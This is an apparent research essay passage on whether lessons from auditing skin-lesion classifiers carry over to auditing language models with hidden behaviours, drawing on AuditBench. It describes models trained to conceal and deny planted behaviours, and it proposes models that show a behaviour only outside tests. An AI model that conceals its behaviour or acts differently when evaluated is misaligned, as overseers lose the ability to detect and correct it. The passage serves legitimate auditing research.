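The models in AuditBench were trained to deny their behaviours when questioned, but none of the 14 behaviours is designed to disappear during a test. Researchers could train a model to show a behaviour only when the prompt looks like real use, and then measure how much each tool's success rate falls.

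### How far the skin results might carry over

One reason to expect lessons from dermatology audits to transfer to language models is that the same definition of reliance applies to both. Renaming two parameters in a prompt and wiping ink off a patient's skin both test reliance by changing the input. The same mistake has also occurred in both fields, in networks with very different designs. Probes found age in a skin condition classifier whether or not it affected the outcome, and translated activations described features of a prompt without showing which ones mattered. The mistake therefore probably comes from reading activations without intervening, rather than from some peculiarity of skin images.

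Auditors of language models can also use known-answer tests. They can plant a behaviour, check that it took hold, include clean models, and look for controls that learned something unintended. AuditBench already plants behaviours and checks that they took hold.

The case against transfer concerns the results of those tests. In AuditBench, white-box tools raised the success rate by 6.7 points on one group of models and lowered it by 3.5 points on another. The two groups shared a starting model, behaviours and training documents, and differed only in their concealment training. If a change that small can make a helpful tool harmful, a tool's success at detecting a skin lesion classifier's use of rulers or ink is very weak evidence that it would detect a language model's hidden loyalty, especially since the classifier has never learned to conceal what it uses.

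A tool's failure on skin images predicts how it will do on language models only slightly better than a success does. A tool that flags an artifact the classifier ignores should be tested again before anyone trusts it with a language model. But some tools for language models have no close counterpart in dermatology. User persona sampling, for example, works because a language model can produce text like its training data, which no dermoscopy classifier can do.

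A multimodal model would allow a more direct comparison. Researchers could train one to call lesions malignant when ink is present, and to deny doing so when asked. Auditors could then try the tools from AuditBench on it, alongside concept directions and attribution maps. Comparing the model's answers on photographs of the same lesions with and without ink would show whether it relies on the ink. Running the tools on a second model, trained on balanced images, would show how often each tool raises a false alarm.
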